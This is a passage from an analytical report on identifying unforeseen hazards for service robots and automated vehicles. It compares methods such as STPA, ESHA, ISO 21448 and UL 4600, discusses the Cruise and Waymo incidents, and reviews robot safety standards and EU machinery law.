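None of the 119 entries in the two published tables describes a non-mission interaction. The closest are a blocked camera, poor lighting and an unspecified obstruction, which appear as causes or examples of errors in the examination itself.

Some of the missing hazards are easy to imagine. In Stefanakos and colleagues' usage scenario for the robot, the patient is in a wheelchair and a carer may help her into position. Neither the wheelchair nor the carer appears in the hazard tables. The chair could roll if its brakes were off, and the carer could reach in to help just as an arm began to move.

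Such omissions matter less in an X-ray room than in a café, because a trained supervisor is present and few unexpected visitors come in.

### Dressing, medicine and chemicals

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, which had found that its analysis did not reflect harm to pets and relatives, used the same division of work five years earlier. Two of its four authors, Caleb-Solly and Dogramadzi, had also worked on ESHA. The team felt that they had treated the human side superficially with SHARD, so they then used STPA for errors by the person being dressed. This produced 41 hazards, including loss of balance, entanglement in the garment, sudden movements and changes of mind.

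The researchers also point out that an emergency stop, a standard protection against collisions, could hurt someone who is halfway into a jacket or relying on the robot for balance. STPA suits this kind of hazard well because the analyst has to consider when each command, including "stop", would be unsafe.

Their criticism about pets and relatives applies to the whole assessment, including the STPA part. However, they drew up the list of user errors only to explore their ideas, and they applied STPA only to the user. An analysis of the robot's own "move arm" command might have included a cat in some of its contexts.

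Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, again used STPA to analyse human errors, this time in the handover of medicine. Their paper also describes an unexpected obstacle, a pair of wheeled walking frames that block a robot's way to a table. They did not derive this obstacle with STPA, but took it from one of several video scenarios they had made separately to illustrate problems in real homes.

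#### Two robots in a chemical laboratory

A fairer test is a study that applied STPA to the robots' own control. In *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task* (2023), Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues analysed two wheeled robots that carry toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals around an oil and gas laboratory where people also work. They identified seven losses, five hazards and 29 unsafe control actions. Their control structure includes an environment box containing the floor, walls, humans, chemicals, machines and other robots.

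One unsafe control action is a command to drive fast in an unsuitable situation, such as on a slippery floor, in smoke, with people in the same room or while carrying chemicals. Smoke is not in the environment box, so Bensaci and colleagues may have thought of it by considering when high speed would be dangerous. They also had two responses to a slippery floor. Staff must keep the floor clean, which is outside the robots' control, and the robots must detect slippery patches and slow down.

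Other entries have no context, although Leveson and Thomas require one in every entry. In one, the analysts wrote only that the controller does not follow the path. Analysts who leave out the context lose their main opportunity to consider what is around the robot.

Bensaci and colleagues then built a mathematical model to estimate how often the robots would collide with something. It includes six causes: failures of the left wheel motor, the right wheel motor, the laser scanner, the communication system, the control card and the battery. The model leaves out the slippery floor and the smoke, so its estimate doesn't count collisions in which a fully working robot slides into someone on a wet floor, even though the STPA had identified that danger.

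### Does STPA find everything that older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison of their method, STPA, with older techniques, including HAZOP and fault tree analysis, STPA found all the same causal scenarios and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases there had been an accident the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. They also say that analysts can use STPA to find "unknown unknowns" early in development. The dressing researchers repeat the description of STPA as a superset of the older methods, but they expect it to involve more variables, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of lower cost.

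The theoretical argument is that STAMP includes chains of failures as one kind of accident among several, so a method based on STAMP can include every result of a method based on chains of failures. This is persuasive as a claim about what analysts can write down, since every hazard in the HAZOP examples could be rephrased as inadequate control. But it doesn't follow that a team using STPA will think of them all.

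As evidence for the comparisons, the handbook refers readers to presentations at the STPA workshops at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The people who developed STPA run these workshops and are not the best judges of its record. Only controlled comparisons could show how it performs against other methods. The four robot studies don't provide them, because two divided the work between SHARD and STPA and the other two used only STPA.

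The claim that the four kinds of unsafe control action are "provably complete" is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the possible contexts are not limited in this way, so analysts can work through all four kinds for every command and still leave out the only context in which someone gets hurt. ESHA's closed categories have the same weakness.

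### Prompts for the unexpected

An analyst could think of a non-mission hazard at several points in STPA. The definition of a hazard refers to a worst-case environment, which discourages teams from dismissing a danger because the café is usually quiet. The advice on process models includes checking what a controller has recorded about its environment. The handbook's list of possible causes includes "unanticipated or unhandled conditions in the process environment".

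This last prompt is the closest to what a team would need, but like the "other" category in ESHA it is only a reminder. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes the STPA control structure as covering interactions with the environment, and Bensaci and colleagues drew one that includes them. But the six items in their environment box came from the team's own knowledge of laboratories, and no step in the procedure would have led them to add a cleaner's trolley.

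Experienced users have also found the last step loosely defined. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that unsafe control actions are easy to work with but "the scenario process feels ad-hoc". He proposes a formal structure to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers look for gaps. This could help a team explain why a robot fails to detect a child, but it would probably help less with the earlier problem of realising that children come into the café.

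A survey of the surroundings could supply the missing contexts. Suppose an ESHA team has listed 40 features of a café, and the robot has five commands. With four kinds of unsafe control action, there are 5 × 4 × 40 = 800 combinations. At a minute each, these would take a little over 13 hours, though a team could dismiss many in seconds. The guide dog would appear in 20 of these combinations, including one in which a "move forward" command lasts too long.

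The same approach might have helped with the hire cars. The region is coastal and full of islands, so a list of places where a hire car might be parked with its engine off would very probably have included the deck of a ferry. An analyst who considered only thieves and drivers could have examined the "disable the car" command thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

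## How does automated driving handle encounters nobody specified?

Dealing with a guide dog in the aisle is clearly outside a robot waiter's job of serving drinks. The boundary is less clear for a driverless car. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the "dynamic driving task" to include detecting and responding to objects and events on the road. By that definition, dealing with a dog, a flood or a police officer stopping traffic is part of driving. But such a broad definition, like the heading "obstacles", doesn't help analysts think of particular encounters. For a car, it is more useful to separate encounters for which engineers have specified a response from those for which they haven't.

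### The operational design domain

Developers reduce the problem by limiting the conditions in which an automated vehicle drives, which can include the weather, the area, the time of day, and the presence of certain kinds of road and traffic. The stated set of conditions in which they intend it to operate is called its operational design domain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses SAE's version of the term. Within its domain, a Waymo car does all the driving and never relies on a person to take over.

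Suppose a developer sorts driving conditions into six types of road, five kinds of weather, and day or night. That gives 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 combinations to analyse. If the car drives on only two of the road types and in only two kinds of weather, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations remain, and the developer does not have to work out how it should behave in the others, such as on an icy mountain pass.

A domain is a weaker barrier than a factory fence because it limits the conditions a car drives in but not what the car meets there. Dry city streets by day still contain toddlers, dogs and open manholes. Conditions can also change during a trip. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them drive onto a flooded road, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). As an interim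 remedy, Waymo narrowed the weather conditions in which its cars operated.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cars that hurt people while every part works, either because the specification left something out or because the sensors and software are not good enough for the conditions. The robot that knocks over a toddler at its specified speed, on its specified route, is the same kind of case. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that needs supervision. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics.

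The standard's central idea is the triggering condition, a feature of a situation that exposes a weakness in the system. For example, a car's camera may work poorly against bright light. If the car turns towards a low sun, which is the triggering condition, the software may not detect a pedestrian on the crossing, and the car keeps going even though the camera isn't broken.

Engineers sort driving scenarios into four groups, depending on whether anyone has identified them and whether the car would behave dangerously in them.

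| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows a van along a dry, straight road | Low sun hides pedestrians from the camera, and the engineers are aware of it |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a carnival float, but the car would stop for it | Nobody has considered a lorry with mirrored sides, and the car would drive into it |

Engineers aim to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they can improve the sensors, slow the car down, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain. To find unknown ones, they analyse the design, run simulations and drive on real roads.

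Driving reveals common surprises sooner than rare ones. By September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads in self-driving mode, with a trained operator ready to take over for all but 74,000 of those miles. An encounter that happens on average once in 20 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of not happening in that distance. Nobody can directly measure the group of unknown hazardous scenarios, so a developer has to infer that it is small from how seldom new surprises appear.

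The four groups also do not help analysts come up with scenarios such as the mirrored lorry. Analysts still need a method for that, and could use guide words or STPA.

### Lists of prompts in UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is a more direct way to remind developers of hazards they might overlook. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, produced it with the company Edge Case Research. Developers who follow it write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Waymo points out that the standard does not prescribe any design process or safety method.

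It does contain long lists of prompts, which are topics the safety case should address. Some are mandatory and others only recommended. For many of them, a developer can leave the topic out after recording a good reason, much as a SHARD analyst writes "not applicable" in a row.

A prompt of this kind is far more concrete than a guide word. An analyst who applies "late" to a steering command might not think of road works, but the entry "temporary lane closures" mentions them directly. An assessor can also use the list to check that each topic has an answer. The nearest precedent is the checklist ICI compiled for its plant computers from records of past incidents.

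Unlike abstract lists, concrete ones include only what their writers thought of or had seen go wrong. A team in a hurry could answer each entry briefly and look no further. A concrete list still seems worth using for a car, since thousands of people know what happens on roads and can contribute entries. It would work less well for a new kind of robot with no incident history.

### From a survey to a set of tests

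In 2015 Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage, the share of the situations a robot could face that its tests include. Software testers often measure the share of a program's code that their tests run, but this is a poor measure for a driverless car because much of the same code runs whether the object ahead is a van or a child.

With four types of junction, five kinds of road user and three levels of visibility, there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 situations. If the tests include 45 of them, situation coverage is 75 per cent, and the remaining 15 are what to test next. But people choose what goes into these categories, and if they leave out horse riders, a car can reach 100 per cent coverage without being tested on an encounter with one.

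Harper and Caleb-Solly proposed using ESHA, their survey of the surroundings, to supply the list. For every hazard in the worksheet, the analysts write at least one test scenario that shows whether the vehicle can avoid it. A loose dog can therefore get its own test even if the vehicle's specification never mentions dogs. Engineers translate the scenarios into a language such as OpenSCENARIO and run them in a simulator, using situation coverage to measure progress and decide when to stop testing. Harper and Caleb-Solly were applying ESHA and situation coverage together to a connected autonomous vehicle.

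They also suggest using the survey to choose training data. A program that learns from examples is likely to mishandle whatever the examples systematically leave out, so checking them against a list of environmental features could reveal gaps before training begins.

They are more doubtful that simulation can reveal rare events. If an event never occurs in a simulator, it may be rare, or the simulator may be unable to produce it, and it is impossible to tell which from the results alone.

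### Checking behaviour against the Highway Code

A test scenario also needs a definition of acceptable behaviour. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition on the UK Highway Code, the official rules and advice for road users. It turns the rules into assertions, logical conditions that a computer checks against a record of the drive. Most assertions are one of four types. Three of these, invariants, pre-conditions and post-conditions, are also used in HAZOP-UML. The fourth, execution conditions, must hold at one reference point, such as the moment a car crosses the centre line. A pre-condition might require that a car leaving a motorway has already been indicating for five seconds, and a post-condition that a car indicating for an exit then takes it.

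Their main example comes from Rule 162, which tells drivers to make sure before overtaking that the road ahead is "sufficiently clear". A computer needs a distance. The team fitted a formula to the Code's table of stopping distances, where *v* is speed in miles per hour and the result is in metres:

stopping distance = 0.300*v* + (0.058 − 0.011*v* + 0.015*v*²)

At 25 mph, a vehicle travels 7.5 metres while the driver reacts and another 9.2 metres while braking, for a total of 16.7 metres. The team calls the stretch of road this long in front of a vehicle its danger space. They then modelled pulling out, passing and cutting back in, and calculated how far away an oncoming car must be when the manoeuvre starts. An aggressive driver needs less room because they pull out and cut in more sharply.

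They simulated a car overtaking a parked vehicle at 25 mph and varied the starting position of an oncoming car.

| Simulation run | Distance to oncoming car | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The simulated car always followed the same path, which roughly matched the nominal style, and the nominal column classifies all three runs correctly. An outside tester may not know which style a car's software follows. A tester who assumed the relaxed style would fail the safe run, and one who assumed the aggressive style would pass a run in which the cars came within a metre of each other. Three runs can demonstrate the check but are too few to show how often it would be wrong.

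The team also applied assertions to a video of a human driver overtaking on a country road. The road looked clear at first, but a dip and a slight bend hid an oncoming car. It came into view about six seconds into the manoeuvre, and three of the four assertions failed at once. The driver pulled back in. Harper and colleagues conclude that a car should keep checking throughout a manoeuvre. Their simulation could not have produced this hazard, because they had deliberately used a straight road on which the oncoming car was always visible.

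*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) extends the approach. After engineers prove that a controller obeys each rule separately, simulation can check whether it obeys them all together in one scenario.

Assertions can reveal an unforeseen way of breaking a rule, which is valuable when nobody predicted the scenario, but they cannot reveal that a rule is missing. Harper and colleagues note that the Code was written for people and relies on their background knowledge. For example, a human driver does not need a rule against driving off with somebody under the car.

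### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 this happened to a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its response, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the two firms' reports. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, led the drafting of UL 4600.

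1. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path.
2. The robotaxi hit her and stopped.
3. It then moved off again to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe state that an automated vehicle seeks when something has gone wrong.
4. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The pedestrian survived with serious injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three technical failures that Exponent found. The system failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself. As a result, the car continued when it should have made an emergency stop.

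The vehicle was therefore performing a safety function when it dragged her. Several methods could have prompted an analyst to consider "a person under the vehicle after a collision", but most would not have been enough on their own.

| Method | Possible prompt | What the analyst would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD | "Wrong value", applied to the report of where the car was hit | The idea that the car might then move with someone beneath it |
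| ESHA | The category "humans", with "too much interaction" | The idea that a person could end up under the car |
| STPA | "Pull over" is given when this is dangerous | The context, a person under the car |
| ISO 21448 | A search for conditions that defeat the sensors | The idea that a person could drop out of view on impact |
| Prompt list | An entry about people near or under the car after a crash | Nothing, if the list has that entry |
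| Situation coverage | Situations that begin after a collision | The decision to include them |
| Assertion checking | A post-condition that the car stays still after hitting someone | The rule, and a test that continues past the impact |

STPA seems the best of the general methods here because its analysts also question protective commands, which is why it suited the dressing robot's emergency stop. The ship version of ESHA might have done better than the original, since analysts could easily have adapted its heading for objects beneath the water to cover things beneath the vehicle.

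The last row of the table points to a problem with ending every simulation at the impact, which is that the developer would never see what the car did next. Harper and colleagues do give two sensible reasons to stop. They suggest that testers could halt a simulation after a major safety violation if there is little value in continuing, and they note that a simulator's data may become unreliable after a collision.

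#### What Cruise's analysts knew

The accident does not show that Cruise had failed to identify the hazard, even though it looks obvious in hindsight. Exponent's finding that the car continued instead of making an emergency stop suggests that Cruise had identified at least part of it. The software evidently responded to some collisions by keeping the car where it was, so somebody had probably considered the danger of moving. The designers may have identified the hazard but relied on inadequate sensing, or they may have considered pedestrians in front of the car but not underneath it. The published findings fit either explanation, but better prompts for identifying hazards would help only if the designers had overlooked pedestrians underneath the car.

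Human supervision could not have compensated for this gap. Koopman writes that Cruise's remote assistance staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. But a car at walking pace covers 20 feet in about four seconds, leaving a remote worker little time to understand the situation and intervene.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The suspension is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Cruise's hazard analysis.

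### What Waymo has published

According to Waymo's 2020 paper, the company starts its work on driving behaviour with hazard analysis, so that engineers build in protection from the beginning. It then runs scenario-based tests, followed by large simulated deployments that partly replay logs of real drives. Before a launch, Waymo reviews the results for the specific domain, vehicle and type of service. After the launch, it collects safety concerns from employees, passengers, the public and suppliers through a field safety process.

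The paper says the cars must handle challenging scenarios that Waymo has "reason to expect" in a domain. Like "foreseeable" in the definition of a non-mission interaction, this phrase raises the question of whose expectations count. The paper's summary explains where hazard analysis fits into the process but doesn't list the hazards, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a particular hazard was included.

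eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that Waymo prepared for rare freeway events such as complex merging, motorcyclists riding between lanes, and vehicle malfunctions at high speed. These are only a few examples, so the absence of road works does not show that Waymo failed to prepare for them. Waymo also coordinated the launch of its freeway rides with the California Highway Patrol.

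### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the best account of what followed, and covers events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from later recall documents, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports the DMV's decision.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
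|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which affects 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
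| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

In the week of the ban, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car holds back the vehicles behind it. Rivers writes that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

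#### A hazard that Waymo had already found

By November this was no longer an unspecified encounter, whatever Waymo's analysts had written down before the freeway launch. The company's safety committee had reviewed the problem in April, and the June software was meant to solve it. In ISO 21448's terms, the hazard was known, but the remedy did not cover all of its triggering conditions. A better hazard study before launch might have prevented the April incidents, but it is hard to blame the October ones on a failure to consider road works.

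Waymo attributes the spring incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second cause is more interesting for hazard analysis because a car that avoids one danger by moving into a closed lane has encountered two things at once, and an ESHA worksheet could easily miss that combination. An STPA analyst could have written "the computer gives 'change lane' while the adjacent lane is closed", then asked why the software would choose that lane.

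The cones are also a good example of the fiat boundaries that Harper and Caleb-Solly wanted to add to ESHA. They close a lane only because drivers recognise them as a boundary, since the gaps between them are wide enough for a car. If a survey recorded each cone only as a small obstacle to avoid, a car designed from that survey could drive between two of them into the closed lane.

The traffic break is the most likely of these events to have been missing from a list, because many drivers have never seen one. But a highway patrol officer would know about traffic breaks, and Waymo was in contact with the patrol before launch. There is no public evidence of whether anyone raised the subject.

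The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo attributes the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances". Eleven incidents in 40 days may be a low rate per mile driven, but the risk to a construction crew depends on the total number of cars that enter its lane. The November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. Waymo had already updated the software for the second recall, which concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, but was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes.

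The interim remedy was to shrink the operational design domain. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and that the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets. This removes the encounters at the highest speeds, but the cars still operate on city streets, where crews also close lanes with cones and police officers direct traffic by hand.

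## What must a manufacturer foresee under standards and law?

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways only after they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. Manufacturers also have duties before they sell a machine, which depend largely on what they could reasonably have foreseen. The maker of a café robot therefore needs to know how thoroughly the law requires it to look for hazards, and whether following the published safety standards would lead it to consider the guide dog.

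### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". It places a similar duty on manufacturers of equipment for use at work. The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal weighed a risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. A firm may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. For the care-home robot, a sensor that points at the floor costs little and could prevent a fall downstairs, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify omitting it. Dogramadzi and colleagues write that the same duty is implicit in the legal codes of many other European countries.

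Harper and Caleb-Solly describe three defences for a developer accused of breaching the duty:

- the harm was not foreseeable;
- further safety measures were not reasonably practicable;
- the cause of the harm lay outside the developer's undertaking, meaning the activity for which it is responsible.

The developer needs objective evidence for any of these. On Harper and Caleb-Solly's reading, it cannot rely on its analysts' skill or care. The benchmark is what a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified, so a developer that missed such a hazard cannot claim to have identified every foreseeable one.

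### Why an open environment weakens the defences

The manufacturer of a café robot would find it difficult to argue that a hazard was unforeseeable, because most of the robot's encounters are ordinary. British cafés generally have to admit guide dogs, so the manufacturer could hardly call one unforeseeable. Toddlers, spilt drinks and loose floor tiles are no more surprising. The manufacturer might have a better case over an escaped snake, but there are so many likely encounters that it may overlook one of those.

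The third defence depends on limiting the manufacturer's responsibility to the conditions it designed for. If someone climbs the fence around a factory robot, the manufacturer can argue that the person was outside those conditions. The manufacturer of a café robot has no such limit to rely on, because it sold the robot to work among the public. The manual could forbid use near children, but the manufacturer would know that few cafés could comply.

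Dogramadzi and colleagues single out these two defences as the hardest for makers of mobile autonomous robots. The remaining defence isn't secure either. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that in an unbounded environment a developer may be unable to show that a longer search for hazards was impracticable, since another day in the café might always reveal another hazard.

They conclude that a safety case should demonstrate "exhaustive coverage" of potential hazards, a complete analysis of where and how the system operates, an exhaustive search for safety measures, and a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Exhaustive coverage seems to go further than the legal test they describe, since even a competent engineer cannot think of everything. Evidence that analysts had considered every ESHA category would help, but if they had overlooked a specific hazard, such as a dog, a court would probably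 give that omission more weight.

Harper and Caleb-Solly prefer this kind of argument to a numerical one because calculated risks are wrong if the list of hazards is incomplete. Suppose a designer must keep serious accidents below one per million hours and divides that allowance equally among ten known hazards, so that each may cause one accident per ten million hours. If an unlisted eleventh hazard causes one accident per 100,000 hours, the robot meets all ten targets but has 11 times the permitted accident rate. However, a developer that has done everything practicable may still be left with too much risk. Harper and Caleb-Solly think legislators should set the acceptable limit.

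### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

The law leaves the method to the manufacturer, and most machine makers take theirs from ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety. Training material from JMTBA, the Japanese machine tool builders' association, presents it as a loop:

1. Determine the limits of the machine.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate the risk from each.
4. Evaluate whether the risk is low enough.
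5. If it isn't, reduce it and go round again.

To reduce a risk, the designer uses the three types of measure from the care-home worksheet in order of preference: inherent design, then safeguards, then instructions.

The first step largely determines what analysts look for in the second. The limits include the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A child riding on a café robot and a waiter piling plates on top of it are both misusing it in this sense. A dog asleep in the aisle doesn't count as misuse, because nobody is using the robot wrongly.

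The limits also cover other people whom the machine could foreseeably endanger, including visitors and children, so ISO 12100 prompts analysts to consider the toddler. The standard does not cover harm to domestic animals. An analyst would still have to consider the guide dog's owner, who could trip or fall, but nothing in the misuse definition would prompt the analyst to consider the dog.

*Fuzzy Logic-Based Risk Assessment of a Parallel Robot*, a study of a machine that exercises a patient's elbow and wrist, is a good example of starting with the limits. The study includes hazards that can occur even when the robot is working perfectly, such as a patient having a sudden spasm or losing balance and falling against the machine.

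*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* supports the same approach. Its analysts described the site before looking for hazards. Four hazards shared the highest risk score: an unexpected component failure, a surprise effect, a vehicle or worker crushing the robot, and obstacles on the ground. The analysts estimated that protective measures would reduce all but two of the hazards on their full list to the lowest score, but they did not test this estimate in use.

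### Industrial robots and ISO 10218

ISO 10218 applies the general method to industrial robots. According to *Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (2023), a review of the rules for robots in the red meat industry, the 2011 edition requires manufacturers to identify hazards and assess the risk from each, with particular attention to matters such as unexpected start-up and foreseeable misuse. It also directs attention to maintenance, cleaning, control failures and staff who approach from any direction.

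Some of these go beyond the robot's production task. For example, a cleaner might reach under a stationary arm, much as the cleaner might trip over a charging café robot. But the people involved are workers whom an employer can train and keep behind a fence.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). "Functional safety" means the reliability of protective functions such as an automatic stop. The Robot Report adds that the revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work alongside people. These changes help a manufacturer protect against a collision it has already considered, but help less with finding new hazards.

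### Service robots and ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the standard closest to the café robot, and the Bristol team contributed to it. The European edition, CEN's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, wearable and other physical assistant robots, and robots that carry people. It has a clause on hazard identification, requirements for particular types of hazard, and an annex listing significant hazards.

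The hazard-identification clause is broader than the waiter's task model. It includes unexpected movements by people and domestic animals, and unexpected travel surfaces and environmental conditions. A conscientious analyst could use these prompts to identify the child, the dog and the hole in the floor as hazards. The clause gives no method for finding other encounters and no criterion for when to stop looking.

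Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding parts of EU machinery law. CEN limits this presumption to the standard's scope, which covers the significant hazards described in the annex. A manufacturer that has worked through the annex could therefore still be legally exposed over a hazard that the annex leaves out.

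*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* criticises the robot standards for assuming that actions are deterministic and known in advance. This is a particular problem for a robot whose users vary widely in health and mobility. The paper also found no standard with guidance on continuous physical contact as a normal part of a robot's work.

#### The unfinished revision

The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, and its replacement was still in the approval phase. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), went to a vote between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025.

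The 2024 draft drops robots that carry people and adds requirements on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. Its change in scope matters for the guide dog, because the 2014 scope includes domestic animals "where appropriate", while the draft scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and does not mention them.

### Hazard lists as a method

A list of hazards is quick to use and helps even an unimaginative analyst. These are the closest headings and definitions in the two versions of ISO 13482.

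| Encounter | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Domestic animals in the scope, "where appropriate" | No mention in the scope |
| Bystanders | People's lack of awareness of robots | Awareness of robots by humans; collisions |
| Terrain | Robot motion; environmental sensing | Instability during travel; sensing of the travel surface |
| Weather and other conditions | Hazardous environmental conditions | Environmental conditions |
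| Obstacles | Localisation and navigation errors | Object sensing; a definition of "hazardous obstacle" |

The draft defines a hazardous obstacle as an object or obstruction that can cause harm if it touches or collides with the robot. This definition covers a guide dog, a glass door and a pram, but the analyst has to think of each one.

Lists also include entries that do not apply to every robot. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* found that some of the hazards in ISO 13482 apply only partly or not at all to wearable robots. A manufacturer can easily remove such entries, but it is much harder to notice that a list lacks a hazard peculiar to one robot or building. ISO acknowledges that the sources of hazards are "frequently unique to particular robot systems".

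Analysts can miss hazards even when a good list includes them. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined three published assessments against the categories in ISO 12100 and EU workplace guidance. All three considered only some physical and ergonomic hazards, and left out factors such as workers' stress and the organisation of their work, even though the guidance listed them.

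#### Woodman's checklist

In 2012 Woodman and colleagues proposed a checklist for personal robots that covered risks from the environment and from users. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, that research concluded that nobody could show the checklist identifies every potential safety risk. Woodman also co-wrote the ESHA paper, so the team was partly judging its own earlier work.

The same is true of any hazard study, so it is not a good reason to discard the checklist. An entry for pets would have helped the waiter team more directly than any SHARD guide word.

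#### What a building can add

A trial in a real building can reveal details that a general list would miss. In *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments*, Ng, Yeo and colleagues (2022) drove a remotely operated video-call robot around four areas of a Singapore university. They recorded 65 failures. Of these, 25 were related to furniture, including nine that involved office chairs. The robot's sensors had trouble with slender objects, so it sometimes got stuck between the chair legs.

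The robot also treated closed glass doors as open floor, hit a small door stopper, and fell onto a staircase even though its drop sensors usually worked. The categories "travel surface" and "obstacle" cover all of these, but an analyst at a desk might not have thought of the door stopper. Ng and colleagues were mainly looking for damage to the robot and lost productivity, so their counts do not measure danger to people. ESHA's category of "linear obstacles" would have been useful for identifying the chair legs, though such an abstract term seemed a poor prompt for a café manager.

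### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer selling a café robot in the EU must comply with Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery. It replaces a 2006 directive, which governs machines placed on the market before that date. Some early accounts give 14 January, the date in the original text, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) corrected. A regulation applies directly, whereas member states had to write the old directive into national law (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*).

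The required risk assessment follows much the same steps as ISO 12100 and must cover foreseeable misuse. It adds rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change as the machine learns. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise from what it designed the machine to learn, as far as it can foresee them when it sells the machine. For example, if a manufacturer designs a café robot to learn shorter routes, it should consider which people those routes might bring the robot close to, such as staff behind the bar.

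The control system must also keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space. This sensibly limits learned behaviour, but the dog and the toddler are already inside that space. A manufacturer that defines the task only as delivering drinks satisfies the wording without considering either of them.

For autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation allows two main forms of protection: an enclosed working zone, or devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A café robot would need the detection devices, because a café cannot fence off its customers. The mention of domestic animals is the most direct reference to the guide dog in any of these texts, and the design requirement applies whether or not an analyst thought of dogs. However, a hole in the floor is less clearly an "obstacle", and detecting a dog does not settle how the robot should behave around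 it.

#### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amends the Machinery Regulation before most of that regulation applies. It is meant to reduce overlap with the AI Act, which has its own requirements for "high-risk" systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which could have fallen under both laws.

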